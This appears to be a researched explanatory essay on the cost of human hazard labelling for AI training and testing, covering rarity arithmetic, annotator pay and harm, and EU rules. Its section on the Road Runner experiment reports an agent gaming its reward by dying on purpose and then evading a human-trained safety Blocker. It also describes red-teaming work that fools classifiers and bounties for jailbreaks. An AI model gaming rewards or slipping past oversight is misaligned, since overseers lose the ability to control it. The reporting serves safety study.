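# Who pays for human labelling of rare hazards in AI training and testing

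## What labelling rare hazards involves and why it is expensive

Hazard labelling means having people judge whether something an AI system encounters or produces is dangerous. An annotator, who may be anyone from a casual online worker to a virologist, looks at a message, a video clip or a pair of answers and records whether the material is dangerous or which answer is safer. Each judgement is a hazard label. Developers (the companies and groups that train AI models) use the labels to teach their systems what to avoid and to test whether the teaching worked. Many buy labels through data vendors, firms that recruit and manage annotators and sell their work.

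The hardest labels to get are for rare hazards, which make up a very small share of the cases a system meets but do serious harm if it handles them wrongly. Examples include a request for help with a pathogen and a scooter falling into the road ahead of a driverless car. These labels are expensive, and much of their benefit goes to people who paid nothing for them, such as a cyclist whom the car avoids or a rival developer who trains on published data. People therefore disagree about who should pay. Some would leave it to developers, while others favour government money, independent funders such as charitable foundations, or a pool in which many parties share the same labels. All of these positions rest on assumptions about what the work costs and why.

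### One case from start to finish

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the process in unusual detail. The team, at the AI safety group Redwood Research, wanted to practise on a harmless failure that ordinary people can recognise, so they chose fictional injury. A language model read three sentences of a story and added a fourth. The team wanted a classifier (a model that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases) that would catch every added sentence in which a character gets hurt.

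The source text was a 300-gigabyte archive of fan fiction. Annotators read snippets and marked yes, no or unsure for whether the last sentence introduced an injury. In one snippet, a boy borrows his father's watch for the evening, and the machine-written last sentence has his mother asking about his class ring, so the answer is clearly no. An injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut and had to have begun by the end of the sentence. Illness and death both counted. Annotators had to label ten trial snippets correctly before they started, and staff audited some of their later work. More than 100 people took part, but 25 of them produced over 95% of the labels.

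The team then fine-tuned an existing language model on 166,210 labelled snippets, counting every "unsure" as an injury to make the classifier more cautious. The classifier scores each new sentence, and the system discards any that score above a cut-off.

Hazard labels are also needed for testing, on examples the classifier has never seen. Ziegler and colleagues drew 100,033 new snippets, had two people label each one and sent disagreements to a third. The annotators found 2,447 injuries. Each version of the classifier missed two or three of them and rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences. The test took over 200,000 human judgements, roughly 82 for every injury found, and still couldn't rank the versions, because the difference between two and three misses is not statistically significant.

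The same experts often help with both training and testing. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped the company with conversations about suicide, psychosis and similar emergencies. Some wrote ideal replies to difficult messages, the sort of material developers train on. For testing, psychiatrists and psychologists also reviewed more than 1,800 replies to compare a new model with older ones.

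### Who pays, who commissions and who holds the labels

Labelling involves three roles that different parties can fill, though arguments about funding tend to confuse them. The payer supplies the money. The commissioner decides what annotators will judge and by what rules. The holder has the finished labels and decides who else may use them.

Redwood paid for the labelling in the fan fiction project, and its researchers commissioned it. They worked with many of the annotators through a vendor, Surge. Ziegler and colleagues could not report what their annotators earned per hour because a third party handled the contracts. Because of a miscommunication with the vendor, the test set was also labelled without an "unsure" button. Redwood put its collection of deliberately difficult examples online for anyone to download.

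OpenAI used a different arrangement for its moderation classifier, which filters hateful, violent and sexual text and text about self-harm. The company commissioned labels on real user traffic but did not release them, for privacy and legal reasons, according to *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). It published a separate labelled set made from public web text and model-written samples. A government could also pay for labels that a developer commissions and keeps, which would leave publicly funded labels in private hands. Anyone proposing a new payer should therefore say who will hold the labels.

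Four terms from economics help explain the stakes. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction. When a carmaker pays annotators and a pedestrian is safer as a result, the pedestrian's added safety is an externality. A public good, such as street lighting, is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and from which nobody can easily be excluded. A club good, such as a subscription database, also serves many people at once, but its owner can exclude non-members. Free-riding means benefiting from something while leaving others to pay for it.

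Copying a file of labels takes nothing away from the original, so the file always has the first property of a public good. It has the second, being open to everyone, only if the holder allows it. Redwood's examples are a public good because anyone can download them, but they would be a club good if access required a membership fee. The safety that labels produce is harder to restrict than the labels, since a carmaker can't easily make its cars brake only for people who contributed.

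### The arithmetic of rarity

The clearest account of how much human labour this takes comes from an experiment with old video games. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether an agent, here a program that learns a game by trying actions and repeating those that earn reward, could learn without ever committing certain errors. Such a program normally has to make an error to learn to avoid it, so a researcher watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours, blocked any action that would cause a catastrophe, and substituted a safe one. Each decision to block or allow an action became a label. The team then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions, and it took over from the researcher for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of play at full speed.

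How long must the person sit there? The total time is the time per label multiplied by the number of observations to label. The Blocker needs a certain number of hazardous examples to learn from, and the person has to look at many harmless observations to meet each one. That gives

C = t × ρ × N

where C is the total human time, t is the time per label, ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the number of observations for each hazardous one, and N is the number of hazardous examples that the classifier needs. The middle term is the base rate, the share of all cases that are hazardous, turned upside down. If one observation in 166 is hazardous, ρ is 166.

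In the table-tennis game Pong, the classifier had to learn that the paddle should stay away from the bottom of the screen. With 0.8 seconds per label, a ρ of 166 and 120 hazardous examples, labelling took 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. It took so little time because the untrained agent often entered the forbidden zone. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, after about 200,000 frames, ρ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that careful, getting the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, which is about 2,670 hours, or 111 days of labelling around the clock.

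Now put a price on the hours. The rates below are round numbers chosen for illustration, and real pay varies widely.

| Observations per hazard (ρ) | Hours of labelling | Cost at $15 an hour (crowd worker) | Cost at $150 an hour (expert) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 166 | 4.4 | $66 | $660 |
| 100,000 | 2,670 | $40,000 | $400,000 |

At the crowd rate, the cost of one hazardous example rises from about 55 cents to about $330. The labeller makes the same judgement, and the extra money pays for hours of looking at harmless frames.

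The formula counts one human review per observation, so a project that wants two or three opinions on each case pays two or three times as much, before the cost of writing instructions or auditing the work. ρ also rises as the system improves, so a developer whose model usually behaves well pays more for the next useful hazard label than one whose model often misbehaves, at least if both simply wait for hazards to turn up. N has probably fallen since 2017, because classifiers now usually start from large pretrained models and need fewer examples, but there is no comparable reason for ρ to fall on its own.

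### What the hours bought

The team ran the scheme on three games and chose a catastrophe for each: moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner. A player can avert all three at the last moment, so the human needed quick reactions but no particular skill. Agents without oversight committed more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game.

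With the Blocker in place, agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well. A comparison agent that was penalised heavily for each catastrophe, but never blocked, did not stop causing them entirely. In Pong, this was because the agent kept forgetting what it had learned. Even after it had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic move drifted between one in a billion and 0.3, so it periodically had to cause more catastrophes to relearn to avoid them.

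The Blocker worked less well in Road Runner. Agents in that game tend to learn to die at the right moment so they can replay the easy first level for more points. An early version of the Blocker stopped the familiar way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker's training data included few scenes like this, and it did not stop the agent. Saunders and colleagues went back through the 20,000 frames of training data and spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels. After retraining, deaths fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, a twentyfold drop, compared with 0.005 with no oversight.

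The 20 minutes spent checking old labels rather than buying new ones were probably the best-value labour in the experiment. A single video game is limited evidence, but the result suggests that labelling budgets should include money for corrections.

The Pong Blocker also worked on agents other than the one it was trained with. The researchers tested it on agents with different architectures and settings, one that used a different learning algorithm, and one deliberately trained to seek catastrophes. It blocked every catastrophe with no further human time. The same four and a half hours of labelling therefore protected several systems, a small example of the first property economists use to define a public good. The danger in Pong is very simple, though, and the Road Runner agent got past its Blocker by seeking out situations that the labels did not cover. *Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu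 and colleagues, 2021) later extended the method by having the agent simulate several steps ahead, so that a human-trained Blocker could also prevent catastrophes that can no longer be avoided at the last moment.

### Searching for hazards, and what the search costs

Outside video games, the base rates are very low. In a sample of prompts from OpenAI's users, Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of cases and hateful content with threats in 0.017%. More recently, OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thinking and 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The last figure means a ρ of 10,000. If a clinician takes one minute to read each message and charges the illustrative $150 an hour, finding 120 examples by reading messages at random would take 20,000 hours and cost $3 million.

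In practice, developers look for hazards on purpose, so annotators see a higher proportion of them and ρ falls. Saunders and colleagues had suggested doing this with agents that explore aggressively early on, so that they run into many catastrophes while a person is watching.

Simple rules make rare hazards somewhat easier to find. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that the word "sliced" near a word like "sword", without "bread" nearby, was a good sign of injury. By selecting on such rules, they raised the share of injuries in their initial training data to about 10%, compared with 2.4% in a random draw. This lowers ρ from about 41 to about 10.

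A more powerful method uses an early version of the classifier to choose what people label next. In OpenAI's 2022 experiment, each round began with the current model scoring 500,000 samples of user traffic. The team then picked about 2,000 for human labelling, including some at random, some that the model rated as likely to be harmful, and some on which it was most uncertain. They retrained the model after each round of labelling, and ran three rounds in all. About 40% of the samples chosen this way contained something undesirable, compared with 3.4% of random ones. For individual categories, the rate rose by a factor of 10 to 22. Threatening hate speech, the rarest category, rose from 0.03% of samples to 0.67%, so ρ dropped from about 3,300 to about 150, close to the figure for the beginner at Pong.

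The search that produces this saving has its own expenses and limits. It needs a working classifier, which needs labels of its own (OpenAI started from 6,000 public examples), and computing power to score half a million samples per round. It also needs the service's traffic, which only the company running the service has, so even a wealthy outside funder could not run this search alone. And the classifier favours content similar to the hazards it already partly detects. If it confidently scores a kind of hazard as harmless, examples will reach annotators only through the random portion of the sample, where they are as rare as in the original traffic.

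People can also create hazards instead of waiting for them, through red teaming, which means deliberately trying to draw dangerous behaviour out of a system in order to find and fix it. Redwood paid contractors to write injuries that its classifier would pass as harmless. In one winning entry, which never mentions a wound, a character insists that he is fine, a friend tells him to look at his hand, and the last line is that it's his only one. Nearly every label in such a hunt applies to a real hazard or something close to it, but t is measured in minutes. Contractors needed 20 minutes on average to find a new failure in the first classifier, and 44 in the final one, which had trained on earlier finds. A tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements cut these times to 13 and 26 minutes. With or without the tool, three rounds of fixing, taken together, roughly doubled the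 time needed to find the next failure. Contractors also drifted towards borderline cases as the classifier got harder to beat, while the researchers, using different tricks, could still find blatant ones.

Deliberately searching for hazards is of limited help in measuring how often a system will fail in ordinary use. That requires a sample with hazards at their natural frequency, or at least a careful correction for how the sample was chosen. Redwood's annotators therefore had to go through 100,033 unselected snippets. Developers can instead test on cases picked because they are likely to cause trouble, as OpenAI does for mental health emergencies. These tests show whether a new model does better than an old one, but OpenAI notes that their error rates do not represent what happens in normal traffic.

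### Why rarity also makes the labels worse

The formula so far does not account for labelling errors. Labellers may well miss rare hazards, because people tend to overlook things they seldom see. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have found it in radiology and airport baggage screening.

Ordinary quality checks can fail to show that annotators are missing rare hazards. If one case in a thousand is hazardous, an annotator who marks everything harmless agrees with a careful auditor 99.9% of the time. Markov and colleagues encountered this problem and stopped auditing at random. For each category, they checked ten samples that annotators had marked as undesirable and ten that the model rated as more likely than not to be undesirable, which revealed both false alarms and misses. People also disagree more about hazardous cases. Two annotators differed on 0.39% of Redwood's random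 snippets and 10.2% of those written to fool the classifier. Even OpenAI's clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable in only 71% to 77% of cases.

The best direct evidence on labelling operations comes from *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), which reports a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete to label medical images. Two of the researchers have posts at Centaur Labs, the company behind the app, so they have an interest in showing that crowd labels can be made good. The 290 participants had to spot blasts, a cancerous type of white blood cell. They competed for small prizes, with $125 per contest split among only the top twelve.

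Two thirds of the images each person saw were the ones the researchers wanted labelled, and 20% of those showed blasts. The other third were feedback images, which had known answers. After each feedback image, the app told participants whether they had been right, and their performance on these images decided the prizes. The researchers formed four groups by varying how common blasts were among the feedback images (20% or 50%) and how participants answered (yes or no, or a probability on a slider).

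When blasts were as rare in the feedback images as in the others, individuals missed 35% to 40% of them and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of healthy cells. When half the feedback images showed blasts, misses fell and false alarms rose, bringing the two error rates much closer together. The images awaiting labels were the same in both conditions. Participants' answers changed because they had got used to blasts being common.

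The usual remedy for unreliable annotators is to ask several and take a majority vote, which works if each person is right more often than not. If one annotator catches a hazard with probability p, a majority of three catches it with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is smaller than p whenever p is below one half. If each annotator catches 40% of hazards, three voting together catch 35% and seven catch 29%. Epping and colleagues found this pattern in older data from university students. When only 10% of images contained blasts, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and adding votes increased the miss rate. If each annotator misses more than half of the hazards, a funder who pays for more votes could therefore cause more hazards to be missed.

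What helped most was a statistical correction called recalibration. When nine people gave probabilities and the researchers averaged them, the averages ran too low. Among images to which the crowd gave roughly a one-in-three chance of being a blast, about 75% really were. So the researchers fitted a correction on the images with known answers and applied it to the others:

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

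Here p is the original probability, f is the corrected one, α stretches or shrinks the crowd's confidence, and β shifts every estimate up or down. Applying the correction to each person's answers raised individual misses to nearly 60%, probably because each person had seen too few known images for a stable fit. In the group with scarce feedback, then applying it to the crowd average brought the crowd's misses down to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. Plain yes-or-no votes in the same setting missed 28%.

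The errors carried over into models trained on these labels. A model trained on the yes-or-no votes missed 24% of blasts, slightly fewer than the votes themselves missed, and the models trained on fully recalibrated labels missed the fewest in that group. These results are encouraging because the correction takes almost no computation. However, it requires a stock of hazards with verified answers, which are scarce when the hazard is truly rare. A hazard rate of 20%, or even 10%, is also far higher than one message in ten thousand. The direction of the effect should hold at such low rates, but the same correction may not bring misses down to 9%.

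### A driving example

Driving logs are plentiful, but almost all of them are uneventful. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *WOD-E2E* how the driverless-car company Waymo built a public collection of 4,021 difficult road scenes, each 20 seconds long. In a trial of the method on 6,391,012 miles of driving logs, automatic rules and an AI model's search picked out 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. People then reviewed these and kept 30%, or 0.03% of the original. Someone watching the logs at random would have to watch about 3,000 miles to find one worth keeping, compared with about three miles after the automatic search.

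The judging that follows is slow. An annotator watches the whole clip, finds the earliest frame in which the danger is visible and writes down why that frame matters. Software proposes up to 64 paths the car could take and narrows them to a dozen or fewer. The annotator picks three, including at least one good one, and marks each out of ten, taking off two points for a fault of safety, law or reaction time and one for needless braking or driving too slowly. Waymo published the marks for the 479 validation scenes. It withheld the marks for the 1,505 test scenes and used them to score entries in a public competition. The marks were meant for testing, but one outside entry, a driving model called Poutine, soon used the marking scheme as its reward during training.

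Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) later added their own labels to 151 of the validation scenes in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* They judged only whether the path proposed by a driving model added any danger compared with the expert driver's path. Each scene took about five seconds, so one annotator could finish the set in under 20 minutes. Three of the project's researchers gave matching answers 79% of the time. Two outsiders were less consistent, as were two of the researchers until the team added more worked examples to the instructions. By the new labels, 40% of the paths in the top band of Waymo's scoring system still added a danger.

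Five seconds is a very low t. It was possible because Waymo had already done the expensive work of collecting the driving logs, searching them and paying people to discard the false leads. The second team only had to supply the judgements.

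## The view that developers should pay

Waymo paid people to judge its difficult road scenes, and OpenAI paid for the labels behind its moderation classifier. Many people think that any company that builds and sells an AI system should likewise buy the hazard labels it needs and recover the cost from its customers, as it does with electricity and salaries. EU lawmakers wrote a version of this view into the AI Act. Labour researchers extend it to working conditions. Margarida Silva of SOMO, a Dutch centre that studies multinational companies, argues that large technology companies create the demand for data work and so can't disclaim responsibility for how vendors treat the people who do it (reported in Arends, *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, 2026).

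### Why the developer

The moral argument is based on the polluter-pays principle in environmental law, which makes a factory pay to control its own smoke. A developer that releases a chatbot exposes strangers to its mistakes and keeps the revenue. If someone else pays for the labels, the chatbot sells for less than its full cost, and people who never use it subsidise those who do.

The comparison with a factory is imperfect because a factory makes its own smoke, while an AI developer does not create every hazard its system encounters. A user may be suicidal before ever opening ChatGPT, and a scooter can fall into the road whoever is driving the car behind it. In these cases the developer is responsible for how its system responds, which is only part of the danger.

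A stronger argument does not depend on blame. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. For rare hazards that is usually the developer, because it knows where its own model fails. For example, OpenAI's cheap search for threatening hate speech depended on its own users' traffic. An outsider without access to that traffic would pay many times more for the same label, and might well buy labels for failures the developer had already fixed.

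This argument is weaker for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer still knows such a model better than most, but it can't see what users ask the model on their own computers, so it loses the traffic that made its search so cheap.

### What the law already requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models, whose failures could do large-scale damage. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, developers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing (the Act's term for red teaming), and assess and mitigate the risks.

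Developers that sign the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) agree to test for four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people. The testers need to know the subject, and the suggested qualifications include a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field. They also need adequate staffing, computing power, engineering support and time, and the code suggests 20 business days for most risks. In most cases the developer must also bring in independent evaluators and give them the same resources. Small companies can ask the EU's AI Office for help with this, so public money may cover part of the work.

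None of this requires a developer to buy any particular number of hazard labels. But a developer probably can't test whether a model helps with a pathogen unless someone who knows about pathogens decides, at least at the start, which answers count as help. The code requires less for other hazards. It mentions public mental health only as an example of a risk to consider, and it doesn't cover driving systems, so the scooter in the road falls outside it.

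Signing is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and adds that xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list. A developer that does not sign still has the duties in Article 55 and must show in some other way that it meets them.

Those duties have applied since August 2025 to models released from then on, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The office may struggle to use these powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain that found the office's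 planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

A separate part of the Act sets rules for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. Its training data requirements explicitly mention labelling. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, has postponed many of these rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review. The amendment left the duties on the most capable models in place.

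Liability law makes a company pay for harm it has caused. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so no court has yet applied it to a chatbot that mishandled a rare case. A developer that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to buy labels that prevent them, though how many it would buy is disputed.

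### How developers buy labels

Developers do some labelling in-house. A researcher on the Pong project watched the game himself, and Redwood's staff audited their contractors' work. In-house staff know the system and can handle private material, but there are rarely enough of them, so developers send most large jobs to data vendors. SOMO counted almost 500 companies in AI data collection and labelling, and found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries.

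Vendors organise the work in different ways. Sama, which has offices in Nairobi, employs its annotators and supplies their work to clients. Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, pays independent contractors by the task. Mercor connects developers with doctors, lawyers, engineers and scientists, who write problems hard enough to make a model fail and then correct its answers. For particular hazards, developers also assemble panels of specialists, such as the clinicians who advised OpenAI on mental health emergencies.

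In a bounty scheme, the developer pays only people who find a particular kind of failure. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes three developers' schemes. Anthropic offered up to $35,000 for new jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) that drew detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. OpenAI's scheme, which lasted about three months, offered $25,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all five of its biology questions. Both companies accepted only approved applicants and made them sign confidentiality agreements. Google's top prize was $20,000, but it paid nothing for simply getting a model to produce forbidden content.

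OpenAI's general safety bounty excluded forbidden content too, and required that an attack work at least half the time. It had rewarded six findings when the post appeared, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250. The post calls for larger prizes and a wider range of eligible failures, arguing that a terrorist group needs a jailbreak to work only once. It concedes that the most likely reason for so few payments is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust.

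Bounties are cheap for developers partly because people who search and find nothing have worked for free. A company that hires red teamers by the hour pays them even for the hours in which they find nothing.

### What developers spend

The best recent figures come from Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023. According to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, its gross revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from companies that make AI models. Those companies therefore paid Mercor about $559 million in six months. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to a Chinese-language summary of The Information's reporting by 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*.

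CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026) reported that investors put another $750 million into Mercor in November at a valuation of $20 billion. That was about twice its value a year earlier. By then its gross sales had reached $250 million a month, according to its chief executive, Brendan Foody, in NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026).

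Dagens PS, a Swedish business site, has collected pay rates. Mercor says it pays an average of $111 an hour, and it advertises $110 to $250 for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers. Across the industry, the average AI trainer earns $31 an hour, according to data Mercor compiled from job sites, and simple tasks pay $12 to $25. One company offered Swedish-speaking annotators €26 an hour or more, but workers on LinkedIn described earning as little as €3.

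If a contractor's $111 is two thirds of what the developer pays, an average expert hour costs the developer about $167. At that price, even the 20,000 hours of random reading for signs of psychosis or mania would cost about $3.3 million, or 0.6% of what model developers paid Mercor in six months. The largest developers can afford to label many rare hazards, although a start-up might not be able to afford labelling for even one.

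Neither the developers nor the vendors named here have disclosed how much of the existing spending goes on rare hazards. Mercor's revenue comes from work on legal reasoning, medical analysis and computer code, and the published accounts don't separate dangerous material from the rest. The market figures therefore show that developers have the money, but not that they spend it on hazards.

### What the bill leaves out

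The main objection to relying on developers to pay is that annotators still bear some of the costs. The best-documented case dates from 2021 and 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Perrigo (2023) reconstructed it in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* from hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four annotators.

In late 2021, OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, to label text for a classifier that could recognise violence, hate speech and sexual abuse. Around three dozen workers in Kenya read and labelled the text, some of which described child abuse, torture and suicide in graphic detail. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, and the workers earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax, depending on seniority and performance.

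Three of the annotators told Perrigo they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama said the number was 70. If OpenAI paid for all nine hours, each passage cost the company between 45 cents and $1.61, of which a junior annotator on $1.32 an hour earned between 5 and 17 cents.

The junior annotators also received about $70 a month extra because the material was explicit, which was the only part of their pay specifically for the distress. Spread over 21 nine-hour shifts, it comes to 37 cents an hour, or 3% of the rate OpenAI paid.

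All four annotators said the work had mentally scarred them. One had recurring visions after reading a description of a man having sex with a dog in front of a child. They said counselling was rare and unhelpful because managers wanted them to be more productive, and one said Sama's managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual sessions. Four interviews are too few to establish how common such harm was among three dozen people, but the documents support much of what the four said about pay.

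Both companies disputed parts of this account. Sama said its workers could see licensed therapists at any time, individually or in groups, and could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax. It said the $12.50 also covered premises, benefits, team leaders and quality checks. BigDATAwire reported a separate reply in which Sama put monthly pay at $210 to $323, which it said was more than double Kenya's minimum wage and well above a living wage. OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and counselling. It said it had understood that workers could refuse tasks without penalty and that their exposure to explicit material would be limited.

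The arrangement broke down in February 2022, during a pilot in which Sama collected violent and sexual images for OpenAI. Sama delivered 1,400 images for $787.50, or about 56 cents each. A billing document classed some as child sexual abuse. Sama said that OpenAI had added illegal categories after the work began, while OpenAI said it had never meant to collect such images and blamed a miscommunication. Sama then cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early. OpenAI put the final value of the contracts at about $150,000. Most of the text annotators moved to lower-paid projects without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. They no longer had to work with the material, but they lost income that some used to support their families.

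### The evidence since 2025

More recent evidence suggests that developers still pay less than the full cost. Much of this evidence concerns content moderators, who decide what a social media platform should remove. Their work overlaps with hazard labelling because their decisions often become training data.

How well an annotator is protected depends largely on who employs them. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) found that moderators employed directly in Britain and the United States generally had good mental health support whenever they needed it, while some working for contractors elsewhere did not. TikTok moderators at a contractor in Turkey had to use their rest breaks to see the psychologist, and a moderator in Honduras described the support as worthless.

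Monsumi Murmu works from a village in Jharkhand, India, where she classifies up to 800 images and videos a day for about £260 a month. She told the Guardian (*‘In the end, you feel blank’*, 2026) that she couldn't sleep for the first few months. Another annotator, Raina Singh, took a job screening spam for about £330 a month. Six months later, her employer moved her without notice to material involving child sexual abuse. When she complained about a later task, she was told that her contract said data annotation and this was data annotation. The Guardian asked eight Indian companies about psychological support. Two said they provided it, and the others said the work wasn't demanding enough to need it.

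Meta was already a client of Sama during the OpenAI contracts, and in early 2026 Sama's annotators in Nairobi were helping train Meta's AI systems. In April, after Meta ended the contract, Sama announced more than 1,000 redundancies. One annotator told Arends she had earned about $230 a month before tax, or about $1.30 an hour for a 40-hour week. That is roughly what Sama's junior staff took home after tax in 2021. Sama said it was complying with Kenyan employment law and supporting the people affected. Meta and Sama did not answer Arends's questions. Kenyan annotators have formed a Data Labelers Association to campaign against low pay and poor mental health provision, as Koebler reported in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (2026).

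Some data workers in richer countries are also poorly paid. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and the advocacy group TechEquity, found median pay of $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for such time. Adding three unpaid hours to the 29 paid ones lowers the real wage to about $13.60 an hour. Only 23% had health insurance from their employer, and a quarter relied on public assistance, mainly for food and medical care. The sample is small and the union has an interest in the findings. To the extent that they hold, taxpayers already pay some of the workers' living costs that developers and vendors don't cover.

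Experts are better paid but also have complaints. One communications specialist said in Bianet's *Humans in the machine* that a client had sharply cut the time allowed for each task and that she was not paid for tasks that ran over. A data breach at Mercor may have exposed contractors' interview recordings, facial data and screenshots, and at least seven class actions followed, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). Mercor disputes the claims and says it acted quickly. AFP reported that workers in other US lawsuits accuse Scale AI of withholding pay and exposing them to traumatic material without adequate safeguards.

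Interviews and union surveys tend to reach people with grievances, and there is no reliable estimate of how many hazard annotators suffer lasting harm. But the number may not be small. Confidentiality agreements stop many annotators from discussing their work even with relatives, so journalists and researchers will never hear about some of the harm.

Poor working conditions can also make labels less accurate. In the US survey, 87% of workers said they were regularly given tasks they had not been trained for, and more than half of those given time estimates for their tasks felt the estimates were often too short for accurate work. Annotators already tend to miss rare hazards, and may miss more when hurried.

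### The full price of an hour

The arithmetic of rarity counts the time spent looking for hazards, but leaves out the effect of seeing them. Both belong in the full cost:

full cost = (w × t × ρ × N) + (h × N)

The new terms are w, the price of an hour's work, and h, the cost of the harm one hazardous example does to an annotator. As before, t is the time per label, ρ is the observations per hazard, and N is the number of hazardous examples needed. The value of h may be close to zero for a clip of a falling scooter and high for a description of child abuse.

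A better search lowers ρ and therefore the first part of the cost. The second part stays the same, because someone still has to look at all N examples. The annotator also sees more undesirable material per hour. In OpenAI's 2022 experiment, an annotator reading the samples chosen by the classifier would have seen nearly 12 times as much per hour as one reading random samples. If the hourly rate stays the same, the developer pays less for its examples and the annotator gets no extra pay for the greater exposure.

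A fair price would cover the protections that the University of Washington's *Who Sees the Dark for AI?* calls for: informed consent, a real right to refuse, limits on exposure, rotation to other work, realistic quotas, trained supervisors, a living wage, collective bargaining and care that continues after the contract ends. Some of these cost almost nothing, such as telling people what they will see before they sign. Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Complex Ethical Challenges of Data Annotation* (2024) adds another inexpensive measure, blurring graphic images so that annotators can judge them without seeing every detail.

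The table below shows the estimated cost of the more expensive items for a US annotator who views distressing material for 20 hours a week, 50 weeks a year. The wage is the median from the US survey. Counselling costs an illustrative $150 an hour. The allowance for injury is based on Facebook's 2020 agreement to pay $52 million to more than 11,000 US moderators with mental health problems, an average of about $4,700 each. The Exchange Africa's *How Kenyan workers were exploited to build ChatGTP* mentions this agreement. The other amounts are assumptions.

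| Item | Cost per hour of viewing |
|---|---|
| Wage | $15.00 |
| Fifteen minutes of paid rest | $3.75 |
| Six minutes of paid waiting | $1.50 |
| Health insurance and sick pay | $5.00 |
| Weekly counselling, with paid time to attend | $8.25 |
| Monthly counselling for a year after the contract | $1.80 |
| Allowance for injury, $4,700 over 1,000 hours | $4.70 |
| **Total** | **$40.00** |

If the vendor keeps a third of the bill, as Mercor does, the developer pays $60 for this hour, compared with $22.50 if the developer covers only the wage. Even $60 is probably too low. People accept a $15 wage when refusing a task may cost them their income, and annotators who could turn down distressing work without penalty would presumably ask for more. The allowance for injury is based on one legal settlement, which may be well below the harm people suffered.

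The full price is still modest by industry standards. OpenAI's $150,000 bought about 12,000 hours of work from Sama at $12.50 an hour. At $60 an hour, the same work would have cost $720,000, about 0.13% of what model developers paid Mercor in the first half of 2026. The burden on annotators is therefore a reason to charge developers more, but only a weak reason to charge someone else.

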